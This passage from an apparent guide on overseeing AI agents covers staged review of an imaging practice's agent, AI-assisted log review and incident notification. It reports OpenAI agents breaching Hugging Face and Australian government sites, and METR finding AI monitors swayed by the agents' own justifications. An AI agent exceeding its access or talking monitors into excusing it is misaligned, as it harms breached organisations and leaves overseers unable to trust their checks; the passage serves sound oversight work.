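A new agent has no track record, so reviewing only 2% of its work from the first day would be risky. In staged review, people check everything at first and less as evidence accumulates. Utah is piloting this approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. Under the pilot's design, physicians review the first renewals in each drug class before the system handles that class with less supervision.

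Counting each class separately makes sense because a system that renews blood pressure tablets correctly may still mishandle blood thinners. The imaging practice could likewise count lumbar MRIs separately from shoulder scans.

Suppose reviewers check the first 250 cases in a class, and the agent moves to the next stage only if they find no errors. An agent that gets 2% of cases wrong would pass less than 1% of the time, but one that gets only 0.5% wrong would also usually fail, passing 29% of the time. An organisation that would accept a 0.5% error rate should allow an error or two, or treat serious errors, such as a wrong dose, differently from minor ones, such as a misspelt street name. It should set these rules before the first case, when nobody has a reason to excuse a particular error.

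| Stage | Review at the imaging practice | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms Reyes checks each request before the agent submits it | 250 requests with no serious error |
| 2 | The agent submits, and she checks every request the same day | Another 500 with no more than two serious errors |
| 3 | She checks a weighted sample, and alerts cover known risks | None; the practice continues sampling |

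A clean result in stage 1 applies only to the version the practice tested. When someone edited the agent's instructions to allow estimates, lumbar MRI requests should have gone back to stage 1. Requests should also go back after a change of model or any serious error that staff can't explain. Reviewing 250 more requests would take the practice just over six working days at its usual 40 a day, which may be a reason to bundle small changes.

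A physician may approve a renewal that later causes a side effect, or may sign without reading, so agreement with a reviewer doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A pilot therefore also needs to follow up some patients and measure how carefully its reviewers work.

### Using AI to read the logs

AI can review sets of records too large for any team of people to read. OpenAI told reporters that it was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Without it, Australia might still not know about the portal.

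It is less clear how well AI readers perform. OpenAI says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But it also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at finding this type of behaviour, so the monitor was tested on an incident that had helped to shape it and may do worse on a new kind. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved and found that its new controls caught far more of the actions, but that test has the same limitation.

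METR analysed the Hugging Face records with help from AI models similar to those in the incident, and the agents' justifications often swayed them. Wijk called the AI "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. A practice could reduce this risk by using a different company's model and showing it the chart, the criterion and the submitted form before showing it the agent's explanation.

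An AI reader can be mediocre and still save time. Suppose one did as well on 10,000 insurance requests, 100 of them wrong, as the best AI reader in Dai and colleagues' tests, catching 49% of the errors and wrongly flagging 5% of the sound requests:

| | Wrong requests | Sound requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 495 | 544 |
| Not flagged | 51 | 9,405 | 9,456 |

Only 9% of the flagged requests are wrong, so staff would need to check each one before acting on it. But they would find 49 errors by reviewing the 544 flagged requests, compared with about five in 544 requests chosen at random. The AI is useful for choosing what people should read, but it can't show that the 9,456 unflagged requests are sound, because more than half of the errors are among them. The company should still sample those requests at random, and use planted errors to measure how many the AI misses.

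The same caution applies to a search that finds nothing. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of real breaches the search would have caught.

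### Who to tell, and how fast

Serious alerts should go first to someone who can stop the agent. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Thirty minutes may be too long for the imaging agent, which could submit at least ten more requests in that time. The practice loses little by pausing the agent immediately and having Ms Reyes handle urgent requests by phone.

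After that, the order depends on who can still prevent harm.

| Who | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician treating an affected patient | Immediately if care is urgent, otherwise the same day | The patient, the error, and any treatment delayed or given because of it |
| The insurer, clinic or other organisation affected | Within a day of finding that it may be affected | Which of its records or systems are involved, and how to limit the damage |
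| The agent's vendor | The same day | Times, versions and error messages, without patient data |
| The patient | As soon as the clinician can explain what it means for their care | What happened, and what they need to do |
| The regulator | Within the legal deadline, or sooner if others are at risk | The facts so far, and when to expect more |

These times are suggestions, and legal deadlines are often longer. HIPAA's breach notification rule requires a provider to tell affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering a breach of unsecured health information. The 60 days run from when the provider knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, so leaving logs unread doesn't necessarily extend the deadline. OpenAI's 29-day wait would have fallen within a 60-day limit, which is a good reason to aim for a shorter time.

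Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*. OpenAI has said it would welcome mandatory reporting. It told the October hearing that, the week before, it had notified New South Wales of another incident within 48 hours. Requiring AI companies to report wouldn't be enough by itself, because the organisations they notify can be slow too. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports an audit finding that Services Australia had processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025.

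Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. Anyone sending a partial notice has to state what they have and haven't checked. "No evidence that credentials were accessed" could mean that investigators searched every file or that they hadn't started looking. For the nine wrong estimates, the practice could tell the insurer on the first day that it had checked all 26 requests containing estimates since 17 February and found nine wrong, four of which had been approved. It could add that it hadn't yet checked earlier requests.

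Ms Reyes should send the insurer the notice in writing, phone a named person there, and log when they reply. If nobody has acknowledged the notice by the end of the day, she should try another contact. The practice also needs an address where insurers and clinics can report problems with its own agent, and someone to check it at weekends if the agent works then.
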